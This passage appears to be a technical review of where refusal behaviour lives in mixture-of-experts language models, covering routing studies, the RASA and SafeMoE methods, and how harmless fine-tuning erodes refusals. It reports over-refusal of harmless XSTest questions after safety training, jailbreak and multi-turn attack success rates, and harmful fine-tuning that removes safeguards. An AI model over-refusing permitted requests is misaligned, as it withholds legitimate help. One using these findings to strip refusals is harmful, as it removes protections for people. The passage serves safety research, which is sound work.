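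A version of the experiment that needs less compute could start from one trained transformer. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) describes a way to replace only the attention module in each layer with a Mamba-based one, then fine-tune the whole model. Safety-training the original and converted models would show whether attention affects where refusal training changes the model. It could not show whether architecture shapes specialization during pretraining, because the MLPs in both models would have been pretrained with attention.

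## Do mixture-of-experts models keep refusal in particular experts?

In an MoE model, researchers can record which experts the router selects for each token. If particular experts handled refusal, the router should select them more often when a request is harmful. The router already learns to assign tokens to experts during pretraining. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), an open research platform for MoE models, compared the experts its routers selected during pretraining with those they selected at the end. Agreement rose sharply within the first few thousand steps and passed 70 percent in most layers by the halfway point. Safety fine-tuning therefore starts with a router whose assignments are largely settled.

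### What experts specialize in

Researchers have long disagreed about whether experts specialize in topics or in kinds of word. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that most experts specialize in something narrower than a topic and more abstract than a single word. They collected the passages where each expert added most to the residual stream, had one language model describe the pattern, and had another test the description on new passages. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. In OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, one expert closes brackets in LaTeX and another completes chemical names. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the provinces and districts of Iran. Early layers have more experts for word fragments, while experts for subject knowledge appear mostly in the middle and later layers.

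Some experts also show a language preference before any fine-tuning. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) found that 18 of 128 experts in a Nemotron base model had a preference for Hebrew, 16 had one for English and 94 had neither. In a second base model, 56 percent of experts had a measurable preference.

A single mechanism can produce all of these patterns. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that a router is usually just a matrix P, which turns a token's vector h into one score per expert. The scores of two tokens then differ by

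Ph₁ − Ph₂ = P(h₁ − h₂)

which is small whenever the vectors are close. Experts therefore inherit whatever similarities the earlier layers have built. In GPT-OSS 20B, the first layer sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in everyday and programming contexts. Later layers separated the two, since by then attention had added the context to the token's vector.

Two quite different vectors can also get similar scores if they differ mainly along directions that the matrix P maps close to zero. A harmful and a harmless request could therefore reach the same experts but give them different inputs.

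### How design choices change the experts

The number of experts and the share each token uses both seem to matter. Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons tracked single concepts more cleanly in models with sparser routing, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, than in Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 2 of 8, though these models also differ in training data. Mixtral's experts show little specialization by topic. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suggest that this is because a few large experts have to be versatile, while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think the likely reason is that Mixtral's developers built its experts from copies of a dense model.

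Shared experts are meant to free the others to specialize. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) found that general-purpose experts formed among the routed ones anyway. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts, yet in the three layers reported in detail, three or four routed experts received 61 to 71 percent of the routing weight across nine subject areas. In OLMoE, which has no shared experts, two or three received 30 to 44 percent. Subject knowledge seemed to be spread over the remaining experts. These figures may exaggerate the overlap between subjects, because the team measured routing at the last token of multiple-choice questions, and such prompts often end in the same words.

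The dominant group also depends on top-k, the number of experts each token uses. When the team cut top-k from 8 to 6 in OLMoE, only 39 percent of the original group's members stayed in the group.

Load balancing has a less obvious effect. A common form adds this penalty to the loss:

L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose a model has four experts and uses one per token. It sends code to experts 1 and 2, and prose to experts 3 and 4, with equal shares and probabilities within each pair. On a batch of code alone, the penalty is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2. On a batch that is half code and half prose, every share and probability is 0.25, and the penalty is 1, its balanced value. The same division of labour is costly if the developer computes the penalty on small batches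 and free if the batches are large and mixed.

Experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a model balanced without a penalty on each sequence specialized more by domain than one trained with it. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) obtained interpretable specialization by computing the penalty over the whole batch instead of the small portions that each processor handles, but this slowed training by 5.8 percent. Developers still have to choose how widely to balance, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns that balancing within each portion can conflict with specialization when the portions are small or come from one domain.

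*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that training rules shape experts. It compares two MoE models with the same architecture, pretrained on the same trillion tokens. In the standard model, the router could pick any experts for each token. In the other, it had to pick from a pool shared by all the tokens in a document. Grouping tokens by their routing produced categories such as prepositions and definite articles in the standard model, and topics such as health, US politics and film reviews in the other. The two complete models performed similarly, but keeping only a quarter of the experts for a given subject lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point in the shared-pool model, compared with 10 in the standard one.

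This result limits what architecture alone can explain. Two models with identical layers, experts and data can divide text differently, one by grammar and the other by topic, so the number of experts does not determine which ones will be useful for safety training.

### How studies nominate safety experts

The usual method compares how often the router picks an expert on harmful and on harmless prompts. Marbut and colleagues count an expert only when it ranks first in its layer:

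dₑ = fₑ(harmful) − fₑ(harmless)

Here fₑ is the share of tokens for which expert e ranks first, measured over the last five tokens of 200 prompts of each kind. Experts with a large difference become candidate "safety experts".

Topic can easily produce such a difference. Suppose that 80 of 100 harmful prompts concern chemistry, but only 10 of 100 harmless ones do, and that all the prompts are equally long. Expert A handles chemistry. It ranks first for 50 percent of tokens in chemistry prompts and 5 percent in the rest, whether or not the request is harmful. Expert B responds to harm and ranks first for 15 percent of tokens in harmful prompts and 5 percent in harmless ones, whatever the topic. For expert A,

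fₑ(harmful) = 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41

fₑ(harmless) = 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

| | Difference, unmatched prompts | Difference, half of each set on chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A (chemistry) | 0.315 | 0 |
| Expert B (harm) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics, the chemistry expert looks three times as relevant to safety as the expert that responds to harm. Matching the topics removes this error. Even then, routing frequencies would not reveal an expert that the router picks equally often for both kinds of prompt but that produces a refusal signal only for the harmful ones.

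The choice of threshold adds further uncertainty. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) compared 10 benign prompts with 10 harmful ones and set the threshold after inspecting the scores. Most experts were still classified as shared by both groups.

Routing on the prompt may also poorly predict routing during the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave an instruction-tuned model pairs of related questions. The two prompts in each pair used nearly identical experts, but once the model began to answer, routing diverged sharply in some pairs and not in others. Counting expert use only on prompts could therefore miss experts that matter only while the model writes its refusal. This is less of a problem for the decision to refuse, which Zhao and colleagues could already detect at the end of the prompt.

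### Routing when only the refusal changes

Researchers can separate topic from refusal by holding one fixed and varying the other. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared harmless requests for code or translation, each with a version that induced the model to refuse. They measured the difference in routing with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.035 for code and 0.010 for translation. Switching between code and translation changed the routing far more, whether or not the model refused.

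They also paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same topic and structure. The divergence was 0.10, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for randomly paired requests. Topic and wording account for more than half of the difference that an unmatched comparison would find. But 0.10 is well above zero, so harmful intent or the remaining differences in wording still affect the routing somewhat. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reported the same general pattern earlier in *RASET*, with routing following topic far more than refusal.

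Routing probably depends on more than topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition problems, all written by language models, and ran them through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem by different authors shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by the same author. Style apparently affected routing as much as the problem did. Harmful and harmless prompts from different collections may well differ in style too, which is another reason to distrust unmatched comparisons.

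Moral content, which is closer to values in the broad sense, does not seem to have its own experts either. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested the OLMoE base model on 240 pairs of sentences that were alike except that one had moral content. One pair contrasted reporting a company's illegal dumping with reporting its quarterly earnings. He trained a separate probe on the output of each of the model's 1,024 experts, and 1,020 probes were more than 75 percent accurate. The experts with the most accurate probes changed almost at random across 11 pretraining checkpoints, so no stable group of "moral experts" formed.

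The probes are weak evidence about what the experts compute, because all the experts in a layer received the same vector, which already carried the moral content. Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the router barely distinguished the two kinds of sentence. The largest difference in any expert's average probability was 1.8 percentage points, but with 64 experts the average probability is only 1.6 percent, so a shift of this size could be large for some experts. He also averaged each sentence into one vector before applying the router, which normally works token by token, and the averaging could hide a strong response to a few words.

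### How much of the refusal signal one expert carries

Marbut and colleagues measured the refusal signal in the experts' outputs instead of using routing counts. In GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE, they compared a refusal direction taken from a whole layer's output with directions taken from single experts. They scored each direction by how many of 100 harmful requests the model answered with that direction applied. They ran this test without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and with each of two system prompts that asked for safe behaviour.

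When the search could range over layers and token positions, the best single expert recovered 78 percent of the whole-layer effect on average. When the expert had to come from the layer and position where the whole-layer direction worked best, the figure was 54 percent. The averages for each model vary widely:

| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | Free location | Fixed location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
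| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 4 | 75% | 46% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 72% | 20% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 89% | 97% |

These percentages overstate how much the single experts contributed, because the models answered some harmful requests without any intervention. OLMoE answered between 35 and 64 percent of the harmful requests this way, depending on the system prompt. Subtracting these answers lowers the overall averages to about 73 and 45 percent, and Mixtral's fixed-location figure to roughly zero. The expert's direction still reduced Mixtral's refusals from 80 to 48 percent, but much of what replaced them was incoherent or evasive text, which doesn't count as an answer.

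The gap between free and fixed locations suggests that the layer with the strongest overall signal does not necessarily contain the expert with the strongest signal. But the free search also considered only experts that the routing count had flagged, while the fixed search considered every expert in one layer. This difference may explain why OLMoE did better with the fixed location.

Because the 78 percent came from flagged experts, Marbut and colleagues tested whether the routing count had helped by comparing flagged experts with randomly chosen unflagged ones. They first screened both groups in the same way for directions likely to affect refusal. In GPT-OSS, directions from flagged experts were more effective under all three system prompts. In OLMoE the two groups did about equally well, and in Mixtral the flagged experts had the lower average under two of the three prompts. The size of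 an expert's routing difference was also a poor predictor of its direction's effect on refusal, with correlations between −0.35 and 0.32.

Counting only the top-ranked expert may partly explain the apparent concentration in a few safety experts. In GPT-OSS, the expert ranked first gets only about 1.1 times the weight of the one ranked fourth, so this count ignores three experts that contribute nearly as much. When the researchers counted all the selected experts, the concentration largely disappeared.

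### Refusal inside topic experts

Several research teams report that disabling a few experts weakens refusal. Those experts may be necessary for refusal without being devoted to it, since removing heavily used experts can damage almost any behaviour. When Wang, Xu and colleagues disabled the dominant group of experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy on academic questions fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, and the model often gave no answer. They did not compare this with disabling random experts, so it is unclear how much of the loss was specific to that group.

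The routing and steering results are consistent with each other if refusal is computed partly inside the experts that would have handled the topic anyway. An expert is a nonlinear network, so it can respond differently to two chemistry requests when earlier layers have marked one as harmful, without that request being routed to a different expert. This explanation predicts small changes in routing and a substantial refusal signal in the outputs of some ordinary experts, and both have been found. However, it combines results from separate experiments, and no study has traced the signal from the harmful words through a topic expert to the refusal.

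The experts probably do not account for all of refusal. A whole layer's output also contains what attention and the earlier layers have added to the residual stream, and directions from the experts alone usually had less effect than directions from that whole output. Even combining the directions of all the experts at the fixed location recovered only 61 percent of the whole-layer effect on average.

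Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts hold the refusals learned in training, while attention carries those that a system prompt asks for. Their evidence is that the two fixed-location methods recovered 76 percent of the effect without a system prompt and 46 percent with one. Part of this gap exists because the models answered more harmful requests unaided when they had no system prompt. Subtracting those answers reduces the figures to about 55 and 42 percent. Marbut and colleagues did not isolate attention's contribution, so the proposed division remains a hypothesis.

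If topic experts do compute refusal, safety training may have to train many of them separately, because an example of refusing a chemistry request produces no gradient for experts that the router does not select. Refusal could still generalise across topics through attention, shared experts and the dominant routed experts, which process nearly every topic. Researchers could test this by training a model to refuse requests on one topic, then measuring how often it refuses requests on other topics that use increasingly different experts. If refusal declined steadily as the experts differed more, and a dense model given the same training did not show the same decline, that would suggest that the topic experts store much of the behaviour.

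## When a mixture-of-experts model is fine-tuned, do its experts change or only the routing?

An MoE model can learn to refuse a request in two ways. Training can correct the experts that help to produce the unsafe answer, or it can leave them unchanged and shift the request towards other experts. The answers may look the same, but the two models store refusal in different places. The rerouted model may still give the unsafe answer if a reworded request goes to the original experts.

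### Two ways to lower the same loss

Suppose the router has selected two experts for one token of a harmful request, with gates of 0.8 and 0.2. Expert U lowers the model's refusal score by 2 and expert S raises it by 3, so the layer contributes

0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1

Let the model refuse once this number reaches +1. Training could correct expert U, changing its output from −2 to 0.5:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1

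Or it could change only the gates, to 0.4 and 0.6:

0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 3 = 1

Training adjusts both expert U's output and its router score at once. If the loss falls by 1 for each unit of refusal score, the gradient on U's output has size 0.8, which is U's gate value. The gradient on U's router score has size 0.8 × 0.2 × 5, which is also 0.8.

A researcher can tell the two models apart by forcing the gates back to 0.8 and 0.2. The model with the corrected expert still refuses, while the rerouted model returns to −1 and answers. Output probabilities alone don't show which experts processed a token. In *Router Drift Control*, a study of reinforcement learning, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that two experts can give identical outputs for a token. Swapping one for the other then changes which expert learns from the token but not what the model predicts.

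### How much ordinary fine-tuning changes the routing

Fine-tuning can reroute a large share of tokens even without safety data. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Moonlight-16B-A3B, which uses 6 of 64 routed experts per token, on 20,000 coding examples. Only 48 percent of the base model's expert choices remained the same. A penalty that held the router's weights near their base values raised this only to 49 percent, so most of the rerouting probably came from changes elsewhere in the network that altered the vectors reaching the router.

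Routing can change even when no weights do. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) froze two MoE models and optimised only the context around comments that the models labelled for toxicity. The router then sent the same comments to partly different experts. Copying these new routes into the base model recovered little of the gain in accuracy, but retraining the router alone recovered most of it. Retraining the router can therefore be enough to improve performance on a task, but a routing change that accompanies an improvement may not be its cause.

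The balance between routing and experts also depends on the training method. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning changes routing considerably, while its own method mainly changes the experts' outputs and leaves routing almost intact. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to an audio and text model, and the router changed about three times as much as the experts in the upper layers. The paper concludes that the pretrained experts could already reason and only the routing had to improve. That would be a clear case of fine-tuning reusing existing experts, but the size of a change is weak evidence of how much it affects the model.

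Lee and colleagues offer more direct evidence of reuse. During training on mathematics, they nudged the router towards the base model's expert choices, which raised accuracy on mathematics from 29 to 46 percent. The nudge worked almost as well when they shuffled its targets within groups of experts that usually work together. When they forced the choices instead, performance fell sharply, and it fell much further when they shuffled across groups. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses these groups. In Qwen3-30B, however, the nudge gave no clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

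### Restoring the original routing after safety training

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ran the most direct test of the two solutions on refusal. They fine-tuned all the weights of OLMoE-1B-7B to refuse three kinds of jailbreak (A, B and C in the table below) and recorded which experts the original model used for the same prompts. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use those experts while reading the prompt, but let it use its own routing to write its answer.

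They repeated the test on a model trained with their own method, RASA, which trains selected experts and the router in turn. The table gives harmlessness rates.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

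With the original routing, the fully fine-tuned model kept 27, 49 and 41 percent of its gains on the three jailbreaks, so only part of the improvement depended on the new routing. Liang and colleagues call that part an "alignment shortcut". They attribute the rest to the experts, though some of it could be in attention, which full fine-tuning also changed. Mixtral 8x7B lost about 0.4 in the same test, so the result is not limited to models with many small experts.

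The comparison with RASA is uneven because forcing the original routes disturbed the RASA model much less than the fully fine-tuned one. On jailbreaks, RASA's routing was already close to the original model's, while full fine-tuning had moved routing five to nine times further by the paper's measure. The fully fine-tuned model might have lost some refusals under any routing change that large. A control with an unrelated change of the same size would test this.

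The fully fine-tuned models also refused between 72 and 100 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, and their accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62 percent to between 1 and 37 percent. The new routing may have contributed to a general tendency to refuse almost everything. Training on refusals alone had a similar effect in dense models, so the routing shortcut may be partly due to the training data.

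### How RASA trains experts and router

RASA begins with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model refuses the plain version and answers the jailbreak. Before each round of training, the researchers check both outcomes and discard any pair that no longer fits. For each expert e they then compute

Δₑ = P(e is active | successful jailbreak) − P(e is active | refused version)

An expert that is active on 30 percent of the jailbreaks and 10 percent of the refused versions scores 0.2. RASA still selects experts by routing frequency, but matching the requests removes most of the influence of topic. Matching cannot remove the influence of wording, because a jailbreak has to be worded differently from the plain request. In OLMoE, RASA selects the 128 highest-scoring experts out of 1,024 in each batch.

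The method then alternates between two phases:

1. It freezes the router and all other experts, and trains the selected experts to answer the jailbreaks with refusals. A separate language model writes these refusals in varied wording, so that the experts do not learn one stock phrase.
2. It freezes every expert and trains the router to treat the jailbreaks more like the refused versions.

The second phase minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over layers, between the mean routing probabilities for the two kinds of prompt:

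KL(p‖q) = Σ pₑ ln(pₑ/qₑ)

Here p is the routing for refused versions and q is the routing for jailbreaks. The divergence is 0 when p and q match. If p gives two experts 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.08 when q gives them 0.5 each and 0.34 when q gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

Training only the router in this way produced harmlessness scores of 0.18 on jailbreak A and 0.08 on jailbreak B, no better than the original model's. This counts against the simplest version of the shortcut, in which safe experts already exist and jailbreak prompts only need to be routed to them. Full fine-tuning presumably changed what some experts do as well as which ones the model uses. Training only the selected experts produced harmlessness scores of 0.88 to 1.00 on the jailbreak used in training. On jailbreak A, leaving out the router phase raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 0.12 to 0.24.

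### Removing and transplanting the trained experts

To test whether the selected experts carried the new refusals, Liang and colleagues restored those experts' original weights in the RASA model. Harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 0.92. Copying the trained experts into the original model raised its harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74.

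The comparison with random experts is weaker evidence than it appears, because RASA had trained only the selected experts. Most experts in a random set would never have changed, so restoring them does nothing. The transplant is more informative because it kept the original router and still recovered about 70 percent of the gain, so the trained experts can produce most of the refusals without new router weights.

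Both tests locate the refusals that RASA added. They do not show where refusals were stored in the original model, or that the selected experts were the source of its harmful answers. The same training applied to randomly selected experts was just as effective on the jailbreak used in training and protected better against the others. After training on jailbreak A, OLMoE's harmlessness on jailbreak B was 0.96 with random experts and 0.18 with RASA's selection.

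Models trained with randomly selected experts also refused harmless XSTest questions at rates 22 to 72 percentage points above RASA's. Liang and colleagues suggest that these models, too, rely on changed routing. But the procedure freezes the router while it trains the experts, and they report no restoration test for these models. Indiscriminate refusal is a simpler explanation, and it would account for both the wide protection and the refusals of harmless questions. On this reading, choosing the experts carefully makes refusal more selective, but many other experts could have learned to refuse. Wang and Veitch's successful edits at random attention heads are another reason for caution.

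Some evidence suggests that the selection is not arbitrary. The researchers also ranked experts by integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each component contributes to an output. The top 128 experts on that ranking had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 to 0.66 with RASA's selection, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give 0.07. Training those experts instead made the model about equally harmless. These results suggest that the selected experts causally affect the model's answers, though training many other experts could also make the model refuse.

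### Why the selected experts are in the early layers

Between 86 and 96 percent of the experts that RASA trained in OLMoE were in layers 0 to 3, and none were beyond layer 5. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how much routing varies from batch to batch, but it could also suggest that refusal, or the failure to refuse, begins near the input.

RASA makes a new selection for every batch, which favours experts whose scores vary widely. For example, suppose an early expert scores 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3 in four batches, while a late one scores 0.1 every time. RASA selects the early expert in the two batches where it ranks higher, even though its average is 0 and the late expert's is 0.1. When the researchers ranked experts by their average scores, the top 128 were spread over all 16 layers, with 4 to 12 in each and slightly fewer than average in layers 0 to 3. The concentration in early layers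 therefore comes from the selection rule and is little evidence of where refusal is stored.

Because the selection changes between batches, RASA trained 234 to 265 different experts over a whole run, not just 128. Given the percentages above, at least 200 of these were among the 256 experts in layers 0 to 3, so in OLMoE RASA came close to training all of the first four layers. Random experts drawn from the entire network differ from this set in depth as well as in their scores, and a fairer comparison would draw them from the same layers.

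Depth may also explain why the sets of experts selected for different jailbreaks had overlaps of 0.31 to 0.38, about five times the chance level of 0.07. Liang and colleagues infer that different attacks depend on shared experts. But the chance level was calculated as if each set's 128 experts could come from anywhere in the network. If they all came from the 256 experts in the first four layers, chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.33.

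### Where RASA's protection weakens

Training on one jailbreak often gave little protection against the others. Training on a mixture of all three raised harmlessness to between 0.98 and 1.00 in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On harmful requests from a different collection, OLMoE scored between 0.87 and 0.99. An attack designed with knowledge of RASA succeeded 12 percent of the time after RASA, 60 percent after full fine-tuning, and 85 percent against the original OLMoE.

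Attacks spread over several messages were harder to stop. After training on successful multi-turn attacks, OLMoE scored 0.68 for harmlessness on a fixed set of such conversations, and Qwen scored 0.76. When the attacker could adapt during the conversation, ordinary RASA reached only 0.20 in OLMoE, and a version that accounted for the whole conversation reached 0.45 to 0.55. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining failures came from routing or from experts that needed more training.

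RASA also made Qwen more reluctant to answer harmless questions. Qwen's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 0.05 to between 0.09 and 0.24, depending on which jailbreaks were used in training. RASA works only if the model already refuses the plain version of a request, because it compares that refused prompt with the jailbreak. The largest model tested was Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, far smaller than current models such as Hy4.

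### Routing drift after later fine-tuning

In the restoration test, safety training had changed the routing, and restoring the original routes weakened refusal. When a developer or customer later fine-tunes a model that already refuses, the new training can itself change the routing and weaken refusal. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* and proposed a defence called SafeMoE. They define routing drift as the KL divergence between a model's routing probabilities before and after this fine-tuning, measured at the last token of a harmful request.

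In three MoE models, drift and the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer both grew as training continued, and the two were strongly correlated. Both grew even with ordinary instruction data, but data that included harmful examples had a larger effect. The correlation is weak evidence that drift makes a model less safe, because almost anything that changes steadily during training would also correlate with the rise in unsafe answers.

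To test the idea by intervention, the researchers added a penalty on drift:

L = L_task + average of KL(p_aligned‖p_current)

The average covers all layers and 100 harmful requests. A temperature setting can sharpen both sets of probabilities, concentrating the penalty on the highest-ranked experts. To save time, training applies the penalty in separate steps, by default once per pass over the data, which adds about 2 percent to the running time.

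The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The first three models trained on 5,000 dialogue summaries and 500 harmful examples, and the others trained on 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
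| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

The penalty lowered performance on the summarisation task by at most about one percentage point. It gave weaker protection when OLMoE was fine-tuned to write database queries instead, reducing unsafe answers from 64 to 17 percent. *SafeMoE*, the version of the paper published in 2026, reports the same main result for OLMoE, a fall in unsafe answers from 62 to 5 percent.

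The defence works well, but these results do not establish that refusal is stored in the routing. In the main experiments, LoRA trained only attention weights, so the routers and experts did not change. Routing drifted because attention sent the routers different vectors. The penalty can therefore work only by training attention to produce vectors that the routers score nearly as they did before fine-tuning. In OLMoE, that means matching 64 routing probabilities in each of 16 layers for every harmful request, which may preserve much of the original activations, including any refusal direction. Refusal might survive for that reason even if the choice of experts mattered little.

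Kim and colleagues also trained every weight of OLMoE, and the penalty cut unsafe answers from 58 to 2 percent. They take this as further evidence that routing plays the central role, since the experts were free to change. But the penalty restrains the activations in this case too. A more decisive test would force the original routes on the model fine-tuned without the penalty. If the refusals came back, changes in routing would account for most of the loss of safety.

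Drift in OLMoE was much larger in the upper layers. Applying the penalty only to layers 8 to 15 protected the model about as well as applying it everywhere, and the lower layers contributed much less. *SAME* (2026), which studied models learning a series of image-and-text tasks, also found stable routing in early layers and stronger drift in deep ones. Drift is measured by comparing two models on the same prompt, and changes throughout the network accumulate on the way to the upper layers. RASA instead compares two prompts in one model, so its selection of early experts does not conflict with these findings.

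SafeMoE helped very little against jailbreaks in Liang and colleagues' tests. In OLMoE, harmlessness rose from 0.47 to 0.53, from 0.10 to 0.18, and from 0.24 to 0.30 on the three jailbreaks, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B it stayed at or below 0.13. But SafeMoE is meant to keep a model as safe as it was before further training. The original models already answered most of these jailbreaks, so preserving their routing could not be expected to make them refuse.

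## What does the loss of safety after further fine-tuning show about its location?

Developers often fine-tune a chat model again for a new task, and the model can then stop refusing harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that this happens even when the new data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 330 harmful requests. Training on a small set of harmful examples raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 1.8 to 91.8 percent. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share was 31.8 percent. Mixing refusals into the Alpaca data lowered it only to about 20 percent.

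Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened the most, in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the safety data or the pretraining text may have covered these topics less well, but they tested neither explanation.

A small repair should restore refusal if further fine-tuning only broke the link between refusal and the model's knowledge of harm. If fine-tuning erased that knowledge, the model would have to learn it again before it could refuse.

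### After 100 harmless examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a loss. The researchers gave copies of the released instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training, on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. These copies answered none of the harmful test requests. The researchers then trained every weight on 100 random Alpaca examples.

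| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 256 safety examples | 0% | 86% | 0% | 72% |
| Attack success, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 60% | 0% | 68% |
| MMLU, 256 safety examples | 66% | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Science questions | 91% | 77% | 96% | 91% |

The science scores come from separate copies trained on science questions instead of refusals. A Llama copy that learned safety from preference pairs did no better than the others, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0 to 67 percent.

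Refusal declined far more than the other skills, but the contrast is clearer in Qwen than in Llama. On MMLU, the Llama copy in the table lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, while the Qwen copy lost about 6 percent of its advantage. The analysis of the network's internals seems to have used Llama, because the layer numbers run up to 31 and Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers. General damage to the model may therefore explain some of that analysis's findings.

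### What the Fisher matrix measures

To find where refusal had become fragile, Guo and colleagues used the Fisher matrix, which estimates how strongly small weight changes affect a given behaviour. For each example, let g be the gradient of the log-probability of the desired answer. The matrix is then

F = average of ggᵀ

and a small weight change Δ shifts the model's answers by about ½ΔᵀFΔ.

Suppose a model has two weights, and two examples give the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average of ggᵀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first weight by 0.1 shifts the answers by ½ × 9 × 0.01 = 0.045, while the same change to the second shifts them by 0.005. The eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and the larger one gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Researchers call this sensitivity curvature or sharpness.

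The team computed a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, once using refusals of harmful requests as the desired answers and once using correct answers to science questions. In the released model, sensitivity was more concentrated for refusal, with the top direction holding 49 percent of the total over the 64 largest eigenvalues, compared with 27 percent for science. Extra safety training then reduced the top eigenvalue for refusal about a hundredfold in most layers.

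After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, the top eigenvalue in the last layer's down projection rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusal but only 1.2 for science. In the middle layers, the refusal eigenvalues kept falling. The researchers conclude that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that turns internal signals of harm into refusals.

The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the Fisher matrix also depends on how confident the model is. When the model gives a refusal token probability p, the gradient on that token's score has size 1 − p, and the Fisher matrix squares it. If p falls from 0.97 to 0.90, the square rises by a factor of 11. A model that has become less likely to refuse would therefore show greater curvature even if nothing else had changed. Higher confidence could also explain the earlier hundredfold drop, especially as the test requests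 came from the safety training set. But confidence doesn't explain why curvature rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones, so where the curvature changed is more informative than how much it changed.

Just before the harmless fine-tuning, the curvature for refusal was low, which on its own would suggest that the behaviour was robust. The curvature rose as refusals were lost, and the rise may be a result of that loss rather than its cause.

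### Reading and patching the layers

The team next looked at what each layer contributes just before the model begins its answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after a given layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives every word a score at every depth. The researchers then calculated a margin by taking the highest score among words that open a refusal and subtracting the highest score among words that open a compliant answer. A positive margin means that the top refusal word scores higher.

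In the model with extra safety training, the scores of refusal words rose in the late layers and ended higher than those of compliant words. After the harmless fine-tuning, refusal words' scores still rose with depth, but compliant words' scores rose earlier and higher, so refusal words never scored higher than compliant ones. Guo and colleagues infer that the refusal signal survives but no longer dominates the output. A set of unrelated words would have been a useful control, since many words' scores may rise towards the output.

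For a causal test, they ran the same harmful request through both models and copied the residual stream after one layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. They measured

effect = (margin after copying − fine-tuned margin) / (safe margin − fine-tuned margin)

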